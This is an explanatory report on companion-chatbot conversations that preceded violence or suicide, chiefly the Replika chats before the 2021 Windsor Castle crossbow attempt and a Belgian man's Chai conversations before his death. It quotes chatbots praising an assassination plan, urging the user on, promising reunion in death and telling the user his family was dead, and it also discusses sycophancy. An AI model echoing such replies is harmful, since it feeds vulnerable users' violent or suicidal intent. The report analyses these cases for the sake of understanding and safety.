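# Companion-chatbot conversations that preceded violence or suicide

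## What is a companion chatbot, and what would count as a final push?

A reader in distress in the United States can call or text 988 at any hour (described in *988 Key Messages* from SAMHSA, the federal health agency). Readers can also find free helplines in over 150 countries through Find A Helpline, which the International Association for Suicide Prevention recommends in *If you’re in crisis, help is available right now*.

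A companion chatbot is a conversational program that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. In 2021 a 19-year-old who had confided in a companion on the app Replika entered the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill the Queen. A Belgian man died after six weeks of conversations on the app Chai. In the United States, parents have sued over the deaths of teenagers who had used Character.AI or ChatGPT. Several of these people were in trouble well before their last conversations, which leaves the fairly narrow question of whether the chatbot gave someone already in crisis a final push.

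### How the software produces a reply

These products run on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast body of human writing to predict what comes next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how the model is used to produce a reply. The software splits the text so far into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks). Given the tokens $w_1 \ldots w_n$, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. It then adds the user's next message to the same text.

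A developer turns this model into a conversation partner by placing hidden text before the user's first message. The text describes a character and usually includes a few lines of sample dialogue, so the most likely continuation is whatever such a character would plausibly say. Companies also train the model further, often on human ratings of its replies, to make it polite and to suppress dangerous output. Shanahan and colleagues mostly describe the model before this further training, so their account fits commercial products only roughly.

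The hidden description is short, while the conversation may run to thousands of messages. As the conversation grows, it extends the original role and partly overwrites it, so a user can unintentionally lead the character into a role its designers never planned. The model draws on roles from novels and screenplays in its training text, so talk of love and jealousy makes it likely to play the rejected lover. Talk of love and death might have a similar effect, though Shanahan and colleagues do not discuss that example. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related weakness in characters set up with a one-line instruction, such as to play a British nobleman. They get the style right at first but tend to break down over many turns.

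A chat log, the stored record of a conversation, preserves only one of the many conversations that the same messages could have produced. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then has the software generate that answer again, it may name a different object that is equally consistent with everything before it, because it never chose one. An alarming reply is therefore poor evidence that the software had a plan, but this does not settle how the reply affected the person who read it.

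Companion products add two things to this machinery. One is the persona, the named character that the chatbot plays, which developers and users often write down as a "character card". *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study that builds such cards for safety tests, includes instructions for writing them. Under these instructions, a card should give the character a clear identity, a relationship role and a speaking style, and the relationship should explain why the user would confide in the character. Suggested stock figures include the protector, the mentor and the possessive lover.

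The other addition is memory. A model retains nothing from an earlier conversation unless the software adds it to the prompt. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examined the code of twelve companion projects and found programs that extract facts about the user and insert a selection into later prompts. One of them, Leon, stores facts about the user, along with their preferences and commitments. Another, Miru, prioritizes emotional triggers and habits. If a user mentions a bereavement in March, the persona may bring it up in April. These projects are code repositories, not the apps in the cases below, which may work differently.

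### Companion apps and general assistants

Replika sells a relationship with a single companion. The software company Luka launched it in 2017, reportedly as a memorial to a dead friend of co-founder Eugenia Kuyda, according to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026). Its slogan includes the line "Always on your side" (Medicine Hat News, 2024). Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked through the app step by step in *Playing Games with My Heart*. New users fill out a long survey about their desires and mental health. The companion then appears as an animated figure in its own room, with a diary and memory features that strengthen the illusion that its life continues while the app is closed.

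Chai and Character.AI work more like catalogues. Users write and publish characters, many taken from fiction, and talk to those made by other people. Rauh and colleagues tested Replika and four other apps, but not Chai or Character.AI. All five contained "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that steer users to benefit the designer at the user's expense. They selected the apps in November 2025, so their findings are weak evidence of what a Replika user saw in December 2021.

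ChatGPT is designed and marketed differently from companion chatbots, but people may use it in similar ways. OpenAI sells it as a general assistant for tasks such as writing and homework, and a new user meets no named character with a backstory, but people still confide in it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) collected Reddit quotations about teenagers' overreliance on chatbots. The Character.AI forum supplied 9,172, the ChatGPT forum came second with 2,635, and the main Replika forum supplied 1,057. These counts depend on each forum's size and activity, so they don't show which product is riskier, but they are a reason to include ChatGPT in the subject.

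AI companions are widely used. Rauh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used one at least once and 52% were regular users. As many as a third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. With use this common, some users will be in crisis regardless of what the software does.

### Vulnerability, timing, and the step from thought to act

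Explanations of a suicide or an attack often fail to distinguish two kinds of cause. Long-standing vulnerability (early trauma, illness, isolation) makes a crisis more likely over years. A precipitating factor is an event shortly before the act that helps explain why it happened when it did.

The Windsor case has examples of both vulnerability and precipitating factors. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) reviews the history of the intruder, Jaswant Singh Chail. His vulnerabilities included childhood trauma and autism, which two of the three psychiatrists thought could predispose him to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Several stressors followed. His twin sister left for university in autumn 2020, his grandmother died, and he could not find settled work. One psychiatrist linked his turn to concrete plans with a rejection by the Army in April 2021. Chail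 joined Replika only on 2 December 2021, a little over three weeks before his arrest, so the app may have been a precipitating factor but cannot have been part of his vulnerability.

An existing vulnerability is usually hard to separate from a final push. Isolation makes people vulnerable and also gives them a reason to download a companion app, so they may start using one when a crisis is already getting worse. An inquiry should start with how soon the violence or suicide followed the conversations, but timing alone proves little.

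Thinking about an act is also different from doing it. Suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan) can last for years without leading to an attempt. Even a firm intention can change very late. Hilliard accepted that Chail, already armed and inside the private grounds, gave up his plan after remembering an earlier message from the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live. At least one message in their conversations therefore seems to have helped stop him.

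### What a final push would be

A final push is a late contribution without which a person in crisis would not have acted, or would not have acted when they did, if everything else had stayed the same. Lawyers call this a but-for test, and it makes a final push a stricter notion than a precipitating factor. A final push need not be the main cause, and nobody has to have intended it.

Whether a chatbot helped or harmed someone depends a lot on what we compare it with. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every night for two months and then dies. Without the chatbot, he might have had nobody to talk to and might have died sooner. If its replies on the last night had urged him to call someone, he might have lived. The same conversation could therefore have helped him by the first comparison and harmed him by the second. People who argue about whether "the chatbot caused it" may have different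 comparisons in mind.

Delay matters because a crisis can pass and help can arrive, so "or not then" should mean a delay long enough to give the person a real chance of either. On a literal reading, almost anything that happens in an evening would qualify, because it could shift the act by ten minutes.

### Five things a conversation might do

A conversation might give the user the idea of the act, strengthen an existing intention, weaken a restraint, give practical help, or fail to interrupt. It might do several of these at once, and each requires different proof.

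To show that a chatbot supplied the idea, an investigator would need a dated record in which the idea first appears in the chatbot's output, and no earlier trace of it in journals, searches, medical notes or remarks to friends. An earlier trace shows that the chatbot did not supply it. Hilliard found that Chail had conceived of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, months before he installed Replika. A lack of earlier traces is less conclusive, since people hide such thoughts. Even if a chatbot supplied the idea and the act would not have happened without it, the idea would not be a final push if it came months before the act.

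Strengthening is harder to establish because it requires judging how firm the person's intention was before and after the replies. The best evidence would be a wavering person taking new steps, such as fixing a date, soon after a run of replies. The same sequence is much weaker evidence if the preparations were already speeding up. Professor Blackwood, the psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution in the Windsor case, thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have bolstered Chail's intentions. Dr Brown, who treated Chail, thought that in his depressed state he would have been particularly vulnerable to encouragement. Hilliard recorded both opinions but did not adopt either as a finding. Tests with simulated users make the mechanism plausible, though they cannot show how such replies affect real people. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*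 (2026) ran nine simulated users through 25 scenarios on Character.AI and classed 35.7% of the replies as harmful, most often where the chatbot responded to a risky intention or harmful belief with supportive agreement.

Restraints include fear of death, attachment to family, moral belief and the chance that somebody will find out. Evidence that a chatbot weakened one would be a log in which the person names what is holding them back, a reply argues against it, and the person later stops treating it as an obstacle. Even then, it is hard to rule out other explanations. Chail told Dr Brown that the prospect of being united with his companion in the afterlife was quite a big motivating factor, which sounds as if his fear of death was weakening. But Hilliard attributed Chail's calm about dying to depression. Both could be true, and we can't tell from the log alone how much each contributed.

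Practical help is the easiest to trace, because investigators can compare what the chatbot wrote with what the person did and check which came first. They may still not know whether the help made a difference, since the person might have already known the information or could have quickly found it elsewhere.

Failing to interrupt is an omission, and it counts as a push only if we think the software ought to have done something. To judge that, we need evidence about the company as well as the conversation: what safeguards existed (features meant to detect danger and refuse, redirect, warn or bring in a human), whether they detected anything, and what happened next. We also need some reason to believe that this person would have responded. A log in which a single firm reply changed the subject for a week suggests that they would have, while a log full of warnings that the user ignored suggests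 that they wouldn't.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

Judicial findings made after the evidence has been tested rank first. In Chail's case, Hilliard heard psychiatric evidence over six days from three experts who disagreed, and explained which parts he accepted and why. But a finding has this authority only on the question the judge had to answer. Hilliard had to assess Chail's mental state and culpability, and did not have to decide whether the attempt would have happened without Replika.

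Full chat logs come next. They establish the wording and the order of events, but they cover only what the person typed. Written records can also be unreliable. Chail wrote in his journal that he would remove the parts where he was lying, and nobody knows exactly when he wrote all of the entries.

Excerpts chosen by one party rank below that, even if every line is genuine. RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with his companion and that journalists received exchanges the prosecution had highlighted. The same caution applies to civil lawsuits, where each side quotes the messages that suit it. The plaintiff does so in the complaint, which opens the lawsuit and states unproven allegations, and the defendant does so in the answer.

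Relatives' accounts are the best source on how someone changed at home, and often the only one. But relatives may have learned of the conversations only afterwards, and they read them knowing the outcome. Press summaries rank last because qualifications get lost in retelling. RNZ refers to Chail's "trial", although he pleaded guilty. Academic papers have the same problem. In one sentence, Rauh and colleagues write that a Character.AI bot "allegedly" played a role in a death and that Chai's chatbot "reportedly" did, but state without qualification that ChatGPT gave a boy instructions.

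Only the Windsor case has top-ranked findings. For the others, the best available source is a complaint or a bereaved relative's account.

| Person | Date | Age | Product | Outcome | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail, England | December 2021 | 19 | Replika | Arrested before harming anyone; nine years' custody | Judge's findings (Hilliard) |
| Unnamed man, Belgium | Reported March 2023 | Thirties | Chai | Died by suicide | Widow's account and logs she shared with the press |
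| Juliana Peralta, Colorado | November 2023 | 13 | Character.AI | Died by suicide | Family's complaint |
| Sewell Setzer III, Florida | February 2024 | 14 | Character.AI | Died by suicide | Mother's complaint |
| Adam Raine, United States | April 2025 | 16 | ChatGPT | Died by suicide | Parents' complaint and OpenAI's answer |
| Boy, United States | June 2025 | 17 | ChatGPT | Died by suicide | Complaint |

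## What part did a Replika companion play in the attempt to kill the Queen?

Jaswant Singh Chail had been planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II for most of a year, and already owned the crossbow he took to Windsor, when he joined Replika on 2 December 2021. Hilliard gives the fullest account. Chail pleaded guilty in February 2023 and did not give evidence, so his side comes from a journal, two police interviews and what he told doctors, which don't always agree.

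### The plan before the app

Chail visited Amritsar with his family in 2018 and came away angry about the massacre of 1919, when British troops fired on thousands of Indians there. He told Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's psychiatrist, that he conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the massacre and to give his life a purpose. Star Wars also shaped the plan, as he came to see himself as a Sith Lord (a villain in the films) who would destroy old empires.

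At other times he dated the plan much earlier. He claimed in his journal that he had been planning since his school days. He told Dr Brown, who treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, that vague ideas of revenge had faded during secondary school and come back during or after college. Hilliard settled on 2021 as the start, but in every version the plan came before he began using the app.

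Between February and April 2021, Chail applied to the Royal Marines, the Royal Navy, the Ministry of Defence Police and the Army. Hilliard was sure that Chail did so at least partly to get close to the royal family, and that he was not psychotic at the time. The prosecutor, Alison Morgan, said that a "second stage of the plan" began when he failed to get in (Soteriou, 2023, *Teen who plotted to kill Queen with crossbow at Windsor Castle*). According to the remarks, the police force turned him down in April and the military applications ended in withdrawal, though press reports describe a string of rejections. The remarks also say that Chail told Brown he started planning after the Army raised concerns about his liver.

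He also told Brown that he would have been unlikely to go on to the offence if he had got the police job. If he was right, the rejection letter in April was a necessary cause of the attempt, though it came far too early to be the immediate trigger. This is weak evidence, because he was speculating in a psychiatric interview fourteen months after his arrest. But he said little else about what might have changed the outcome, and he was turned down for the job months before he met the chatbot.

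In September he searched the internet for "Sandringham Christmas" (Sandringham is the royal estate in Norfolk). He tried to get a firearm, then bought the crossbow on 9 November, had it sent to a workplace instead of his home, and practised with it. He was still buying equipment in early December, around the time he joined Replika.

### What Chail and the chatbot wrote

Chail exchanged 5,280 messages with his companion, a persona he named Sarai, according to The Guardian's *AI chatbot ‘encouraged’ man who planned to kill queen, court told* (2023). That is an average of about 230 a day over the 23 days from 2 to 24 December. Blackwood told the court that many were sexually explicit. Prosecutors chose the exchanges that journalists saw, so nobody can tell from these extracts how typical they were. But Morgan was trying to prove that Chail knew what he was doing, not that Replika was to blame,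 so she had less reason than a plaintiff would to pick the most damning replies.

On 5 December Chail told the chatbot that he was an assassin, and asked whether it still thought he was a good person and whether it still loved him. Hilliard gives these questions but not the answers. Reports of the court hearings include replies that fit the questions, but don't date them. Soteriou reported that the chatbot said it was impressed, that he was "very good" and that it liked the idea of assassins. When he asked if it still loved him, it replied "Absolutely I do", according to BBC News' *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

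On 11 December the chatbot asked Chail what would happen once he had achieved his purpose, and he said that he would probably die. It said that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. He talked about the two of them meeting after death. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said it did not. The next day he described hearing voices in the static of his car radio.

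In the best-known exchange, on 17 December, Chail wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and the chatbot answered, "That's very wise." Soteriou prints the chatbot's next line, about his being very well trained, as part of the same reply, but the screenshots described by BBC News show that Chail asked why before the chatbot said it. They also show that the chatbot's lines included written gestures, a nod and then a smile. Chail asked whether it thought he would be able to do it, and whether he could even if the Queen was at Windsor. It said yes to both. In another exchange, which BBC News (2023) showed in its live coverage of the sentencing, Chail asked whether he had to try, and the chatbot told him, "you have to".

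None of these encouraging replies appears in the published sentencing remarks. Hilliard quotes Chail's declaration of 17 December but not the chatbot's answer. That answer, which made the case famous, comes from press reports of the prosecution's evidence. The reports are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they are not a judicial finding that its words had any effect.

On 18 December Chail seemed to doubt the relationship. He wrote that Sarai loved him because of its programming and asked how much of it was a lie. The chatbot replied that it was an AI and "a robot through and through". By the next day it was telling him again that their love was real.

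Jaswant Singh Chail recorded a video on 21 December saying he would assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked the chatbot whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. He booked a train ticket to Windsor the same day and travelled there on the 23rd, after telling his family he was starting training with the Royal Marines. On Christmas Eve he told the chatbot that he would die the next day. It said it would never let that happen but agreed that they would be united in death. The same promise comes up in later cases.

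Sarai clearly both encouraged and discouraged Chail, but in the exchanges that the judge and the press describe, the chatbot objected only to his death and never to his killing anyone. The role of a devoted girlfriend might explain both responses. Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play suggests that software continuing that part would be likely to admire his mission and beg him not to die. Valentina Pitardi, who co-wrote a study of Replika's effects on users, told BBC News that AI friends always agree with the user. Sarai mostly agreed with Chail, but its main disagreement, over his death, mattered a great deal.

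### How the attempt ended

At 08:06 on Christmas morning, after about two hours in the castle grounds, Chail sent the video to his sister and about thirty other people. In the message with it, he wrote that his death was near. A few minutes later, a protection officer saw him walking slowly through the private grounds and asked if he could help. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He dropped the crossbow when ordered to, then repeated that he was there to kill her.

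In police interviews two months later, Chail said he had already given up his plan when he approached the officer. While waiting in what he called the perfect position, he had remembered Sarai telling him earlier that month that his purpose was to live. He concluded that his purpose was not to kill anyone, so he came out of hiding. He denied the detectives' suggestion that he had surrendered because he could see the plan failing. Hilliard accepted his account, writing that Chail remembered what Sarai had said "and so he abandoned his plan."

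Chail may have credited an angel with a decision that had other causes. He was interviewed before he started antipsychotic medication, and earlier that month he had told staff at Broadmoor that three imagined men had disappeared but Sarai remained. The message at 08:06 also fits poorly with the idea that he had given up, although he told police that he didn't care whether the officers shot or arrested him, so he could have abandoned the killing and still expected to die. Dr Hafferty, a psychiatrist called by the defence, doubted that he would ever have gone through with it. Hafferty told the court that Chail had expected a "heroic end" before he got near the Queen and was surprised to get as far as he did, according to The Independent's *Teen who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow*.

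Even so, there is better evidence that this message influenced him than that any of the encouraging ones did. Chail himself named it and explained how it had changed his mind, and a judge believed him. The message was two weeks old by then, so investigators who look only at the last night of a conversation could miss the message that mattered most.

### Three psychiatrists and the judge

The experts disagreed about nearly everything except that Chail had been lonely and low. Hilliard summarises their evidence and then gives his own conclusions:

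| | Contact with Chail | Psychosis | Autism | Depression | Sarai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Brown | Treated him from November 2022 | Yes, a first episode | Yes | Mild to moderate | He was vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to give |
| Professor Blackwood | One four-hour interview | No | Some traits, no diagnosis | Mild to moderate at most | He knew it was an AI, but it may have reinforced his intentions |
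| Dr Hafferty | Treated him from February to November 2022 | Yes, with critically impaired judgement | Yes | At least moderate | He later said for months that it was real |
| Hilliard | Heard all three over six days | Yes by 25 December, beginning in September at the earliest | Yes | On the border of mild and moderate | His belief that he was talking to an angel was a delusion |

Much of the argument was about whether Chail understood that Sarai was software. Blackwood cited the messages of 18 December, in which Chail wondered whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming, as evidence that he had not lost touch with reality. In court Blackwood was a little more guarded, calling himself "neutral" on whether Chail had realised that the character was artificial, according to The Guardian. Morgan went further, saying that Chail had been testing the technology and became very emotional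 when it gave answers he did not expect.

Hafferty replied that Chail asked the question but never accepted the answer. The day after the chatbot called itself a robot, Chail sought reassurance that its love was genuine, and he kept insisting that they would be together after his death. Hilliard found this more convincing, and it seems the better reading of those two days, because someone only testing a program has no need for reassurance that it loves him.

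They also disagreed about Chail's imagined companions. He had seen and heard such figures since childhood, and in recent years they were three men and a woman. Blackwood thought Chail called them up at will to ease his loneliness and knew they were unreal. Hilliard reasoned that if Chail had controlled Sarai, he should have been able to summon her whenever he wished. But she disappeared after he started antipsychotic medication, and the prospect of losing her distressed him.

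The dispute over psychosis leaves open whether the chatbot mattered. Blackwood and Brown disagreed about both psychosis and autism, so their shared suspicion that the chatbot had some reinforcing effect carries some weight. But both were tentative, and neither said that Chail would have stayed at home without the chatbot.

Brown told the court that the relationship with Sarai was "really pertinent to his diagnosis of psychosis" (BBC News, 2023). The judge partly agreed, treating belief in Sarai as one of three important features of Chail's state of mind by Christmas, along with his sense of purpose and his identity as a Sith Lord. He thought it reasonably possible that the imaginary friends Chail had as a traumatised child had come back in a new form. The day after his arrest, Chail told doctors that the app and a female voice he had heard were the same person. Replika may therefore have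 let him get written replies from a figure already in his mind.

But Hilliard found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became psychotic, and that it was not a product of mental illness. The psychosis then centred on what already preoccupied him. The evidence does not show that Replika started the psychosis either. The judge could not say exactly when it began, but Brown and Hafferty believed that Chail was already psychotic in September, more than two months before he joined the app.

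### The sentence, and any appeal

Because of these findings, Hilliard gave Chail a hybrid order, which combines a prison sentence with hospital treatment. Brown had recommended a hospital order, under which Chail would have been treated without a prison term. Hilliard decided that Chail was too culpable for that, since he had formed the plan and acted on it while well. The prison term was nine years (44 months for the offence under the Treason Act 1842, 16 for carrying the weapon and 48 for threats to kill), followed by up to five years under supervision. Chail was to stay at Broadmoor until he was well enough for prison, and his time in hospital would count towards the sentence.

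The judge shortened each term because of Chail's mental disorder and his guilty plea, and made small allowances for his age, remorse and clean record. The judge did not list the chatbot's encouragement as a separate mitigating factor, and he made no finding about Replika's maker, Luka, which was not a party to the case.

No appeal judgment appears to have been published. The official case page, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R -v- Chail* (2023), lists only the sentencing remarks, but it is dated the day of the sentence and might not show a later appeal.

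### What Replika's founder has said

Luka did not immediately respond to questions about the July 2023 hearings, according to Vice's *Man Who Tried to Kill Queen With Crossbow Encouraged By AI Chatbot*, and BBC News was still waiting for a reply when Chail was sentenced in October. The following month, Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Chayka (2023) that people can make an AI say anything and that no company can offer everyone a completely safe conversation. The magazine article, *Your A.I. Companion Will Support You No Matter What*, opens with Chail's case but presents her remarks as a comment on Replika's general risks, not as an answer about him.

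The most direct comment is second-hand, from TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), which summarises a May 2025 interview. According to the summary, Kuyda said that the early models were highly agreeable and not very smart, and that one of them went along with a user who floated the idea of killing the Queen. Replika had deliberately made those models very affectionate towards users to compensate for their limitations. She concluded that agreeing with everything a user says is not a safe design. The summary wrongly dates the episode to 2019 or 2020, so its wording also calls for some caution.

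If the summary is roughly accurate, it is an important admission, because Kuyda, the founder, describes excessive affection as a product decision. People often describe sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, as an accident of training. Her description also fits the replies that prosecutors showed the court, but she does not admit that the replies caused anything, and she has not used it to argue for legislation. According to *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (Rödder, 2026), she argued in an interview published that year that industry standards, not lawmakers, should guide how AI therapy apps develop.

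Replika restricted erotic role-play by its chatbots in February 2023. Kuyda told Chayka that the aim was safety and that the company may have gone too far. Within weeks, Replika restored the feature for existing users. A filter on sexual content would have changed much of what Chail read in December 2021, but not necessarily the chatbot's reply when he said he was an assassin.

### Which of the five contributions does the evidence support?

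Replika did not give Chail the idea of killing the Queen, and even the smaller decisions seem to have started with him. In the judge's summaries, he talks about meeting after death and asks about going early, and the chatbot agrees. The chatbot did propose romantic role-play on 9 December. Chail had already asked whether it loved him, but the suggestion must have deepened his attachment.

The chatbot plausibly strengthened Chail's intention. On 17 December he asked whether he would be able to do it, which suggests he had doubts, and the chatbot told him that he would. Four days later he recorded the video. But he had bought the crossbow in November and was collecting equipment before most of these conversations took place, so the later steps may have been the next ones in his plan. Chayka's claim that the chatbot let Chail work through his ideas without pushback fits the evidence much better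 than his stronger claim that Chail seems to have found the motivation for the attack through it. The stronger claim goes too far given the months of preparation.

Chail said the imagined figures encouraged him too. He told Blackwood that they said he was on the right path, and he told Brown that they had encouraged him without ever telling him to kill the Queen. Without the chatbot's replies in December, he might still have heard much the same message from them. This weakens the claim that he would not have acted without Replika's encouragement, but does not refute it. A companion that answers within seconds and remembers what he said could have been more persuasive than voices he sometimes recognised as his own invention.

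The exchange of 22 December is the most likely to have given Chail a final push, because it concerned timing. He asked if he could act early, received reassurance and booked his ticket that day. It is unclear from the published remarks whether the reassurance or the booking came first, or what date he had originally planned. He had announced his intention on video the day before, so the reassurance probably did not decide whether he would go, but it could have made him go sooner. That would have mattered only if the extra days would have given somebody a real chance to notice, or given him time to change his mind.

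The evidence that the chatbot weakened Chail's restraints is mixed. He raised three possible obstacles: that he might be a bad person, that he might be mad, and that he would die. The chatbot reassured him about the first two, but this doesn't seem to have worked very well. In the journal he tried to send his sister on Christmas morning, he still wrote that he was not a good person, since he was trying to kill a woman of 95, and still called himself delusional. Some of those entries may be older than the chats, though. It is harder to judge whether the chatbot made him less afraid of dying, since the promised reunion and his depression could each explain why he was calm about it.

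Sarai gave Chail little practical help. He planned the journey and the break-in through ordinary searches and purchases, and being told that he was well trained gave him no new skill. The possible exception is his choice of location. He wrote in his journal that a voice had told him his target would be where he planned, although Sarai had said that the target would be at a castle. The Queen was at Windsor that Christmas because of the pandemic, so Sarai would have made a large practical difference if it had turned him from Sandringham to Windsor. But Chail was the one who mentioned Windsor in the exchange about whether he could succeed, and he could have learned where the Queen was from the news.

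The case against Replika is strongest on its failure to interrupt. Chail first called himself an assassin twenty days before his arrest. He wrote in the journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, so the app held a warning that his family did not have. Nothing in the remarks or the press reports suggests that any safeguard was triggered. They also don't show what safeguards Replika had in 2021, or whether anyone at the company could have seen the messages. By late 2023, at least one competitor's chatbot could refuse. When Chayka tried to get one of Meta's chatbot characters to support an attack on Windsor Castle, it replied that this was not cool.

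Some developers would say that a companion app shouldn't interrupt its users. Jerry Meng, who founded the uncensored app Kindroid, told Chayka that users are really talking to themselves and that nobody should police private thoughts. This is a serious argument against scanning chats and reporting people to the police, but it does little to defend telling a man that his plan to kill someone is wise, because Replika could have stopped doing that without reporting him to anyone.

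There is better evidence here than in most cases that Chail would have listened to a refusal. By his own account, one sentence about his own life and purpose stayed with him for two weeks and stopped him at the castle. A reply on 17 December that opposed the killing just as plainly might have stopped him before he booked the train, though he might instead have taken it as one more rejection and stopped confiding.

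The answer is different if the comparison is with no chatbot at all. Chail would still have had the plan, the crossbow, the depression and probably the voices. He would most likely still have gone to Windsor that winter, but without the message of 11 December to remember there.

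## What is known about the Belgian man who died after talking to a Chai chatbot?

Almost everything known about the Belgian case comes from one newspaper, the French-language daily La Libre. On 28 March 2023 it published an interview with the widow of a man who had died by suicide a few weeks earlier, after six weeks of conversations with a persona called Eliza on the app Chai. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be* (2023) uses the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire for the couple. Claire wanted to protect their two young children from publicity and would not say exactly when Pierre died.

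### Two years of worry before the app

Pierre was in his thirties and worked as a researcher in the health sector. His employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate, but the results of his latest publication disappointed him and he put the thesis aside. He began reading about climate change instead, with his usual thoroughness. Claire noticed the first signs of trouble about two years before she spoke to the newspaper. Pierre always kept *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the dangers of unchecked economic growth, at hand. He withdrew from his family, became very religious and told Claire that he no longer saw any human solution to global warming. He placed his remaining hope in technology and artificial intelligence.

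La Libre is inconsistent about where that hope came from. Claire says it grew out of his reading, apparently before he started talking to Eliza. Near the end of the article, the newspaper writes that he became convinced through Eliza that AI would save the planet. Claire's version seems more likely, since she watched the change happen, but the chatbot could still have turned his hope into a conviction.

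He had also been through a difficult period a year earlier, well before he found the app. Claire was so worried that she pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment, and told him he was "an original". The visit shows that Pierre was already vulnerable. But he got through that period without the chatbot or a hospital stay, which somewhat supports the view that something changed later. La Libre doesn't say whether he was suicidal at the time.

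### Six weeks with Eliza

Pierre told his wife, Claire, that Eliza was a chatbot from an American start-up, and at first she paid little attention. He typed more and more frantically on his phone and laptop, until nothing else seemed to exist for him. Claire compared the chatbot to a drug he took morning and evening. She learned what he and the chatbot had written only after his death, when the family found the conversations saved on his devices. The family gave La Libre access to them.

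According to the newspaper, Eliza had an answer to every question, almost always adopted Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. This is a journalist's summary of six weeks of text, and outsiders can check it against only a handful of printed lines. Those lines are translations, so their exact wording is uncertain. One English version calls the couple's promised home after death "paradise", while Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* calls it "heaven".

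The conversations began with fairly rational talk about overpopulation and economic growth. Later the chatbot told Pierre it felt that he loved it more than he loved Claire, that it would stay with him forever, and that they would live together as one person in paradise. When he worried about what would happen to his wife and children, it answered that they were dead.

This last reply may be the most significant in the published excerpts. Concern for his family may have helped keep Pierre alive, and the chatbot treated it as if it no longer applied. But we don't know if he believed the reply or raised the subject again, so the reply is only partial evidence that the chatbot weakened one of his reasons to stay alive.

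The best-known part of the story is Pierre's offer to sacrifice himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through AI. This comes from Claire's description of the log. La Libre prints neither his words nor the chatbot's answer, a serious gap because it leaves unclear whether the chatbot accepted the offer or refused it. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) reports that the chatbot seemed to encourage him, but it appears to rely on La Libre for what the conversations contained, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

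La Libre prints the final exchange, which it describes as word for word. The chatbot asked Pierre why, if he wanted to die, he had not done so sooner, and he said that he probably hadn't been ready. It asked whether he still wanted to join it, and he said yes. He asked for a hug, it agreed, and the log ends. The chatbot did not suggest in this exchange that he talk to anyone else.

Two of his other answers make his history less clear. The chatbot referred to an earlier suicide attempt in one of its questions, and he replied as though he had made one, but the newspaper doesn't explain this. He also said he had been suicidal once before, after reading a Bible verse that he took as a sign from Eliza. That episode would have come after he started using the app. It also suggests he believed Eliza could reach him outside the app, which might point to psychosis, though nobody has published a diagnosis.

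The article doesn't say how long after this exchange Pierre died. The chatbot's questions are much more likely to have finally prompted his suicide if he died an hour later than if he died a week later.

Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI expert who put the family in touch with La Libre, also read the exchanges. In an interview with Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, she said that after the word suicide came up, the conversation carried on as if nothing had happened, and that Eliza had told Pierre he must separate his mind from his body. She is not a neutral witness, because she was helping the family, but she is a second reader who noticed that nothing interrupted the conversation.

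De Ketelaere's theory about the cause is much weaker. She thought somebody was amusing himself at Pierre's expense through the chatbot, because some replies, such as "Work sucks", seemed so human. In the same interview she acknowledged that Chai's rules barred developers from typing replies live, although they could give a persona samples of human dialogue. The underlying model could also produce slang by itself, since it had learned from film subtitles, chat rooms and office emails. De Ketelaere also called it a lie when Eliza claimed to remember an earlier discussion. But less than three weeks later, Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023), in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, told the Belgian data protection authority that Chai's chatbots do remember what users share in previous conversations.

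### Would he have lived without Eliza?

Claire said she was convinced that Pierre would still be alive without the six weeks of conversations. La Libre reports that a psychiatrist whom Pierre consulted from time to time shared her view. Their opinions deserve weight because both had known him. But Claire was judging in hindsight, as a relative, and La Libre gives the psychiatrist's opinion in a single sentence, without quoting him or saying whether he had seen the log.

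Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, thought the public story was a little too simple. VRT and the magazine Knack had known about the case for weeks before La Libre published it. Before a planned interview with Claire, VRT asked an AI expert acting as the family's go-between whether Pierre had psychological problems before he found Eliza, might have been psychotic, or was taking psychiatric medication. The go-between, whom Verheyden did not name, dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational, and VRT did not take part in the interview.

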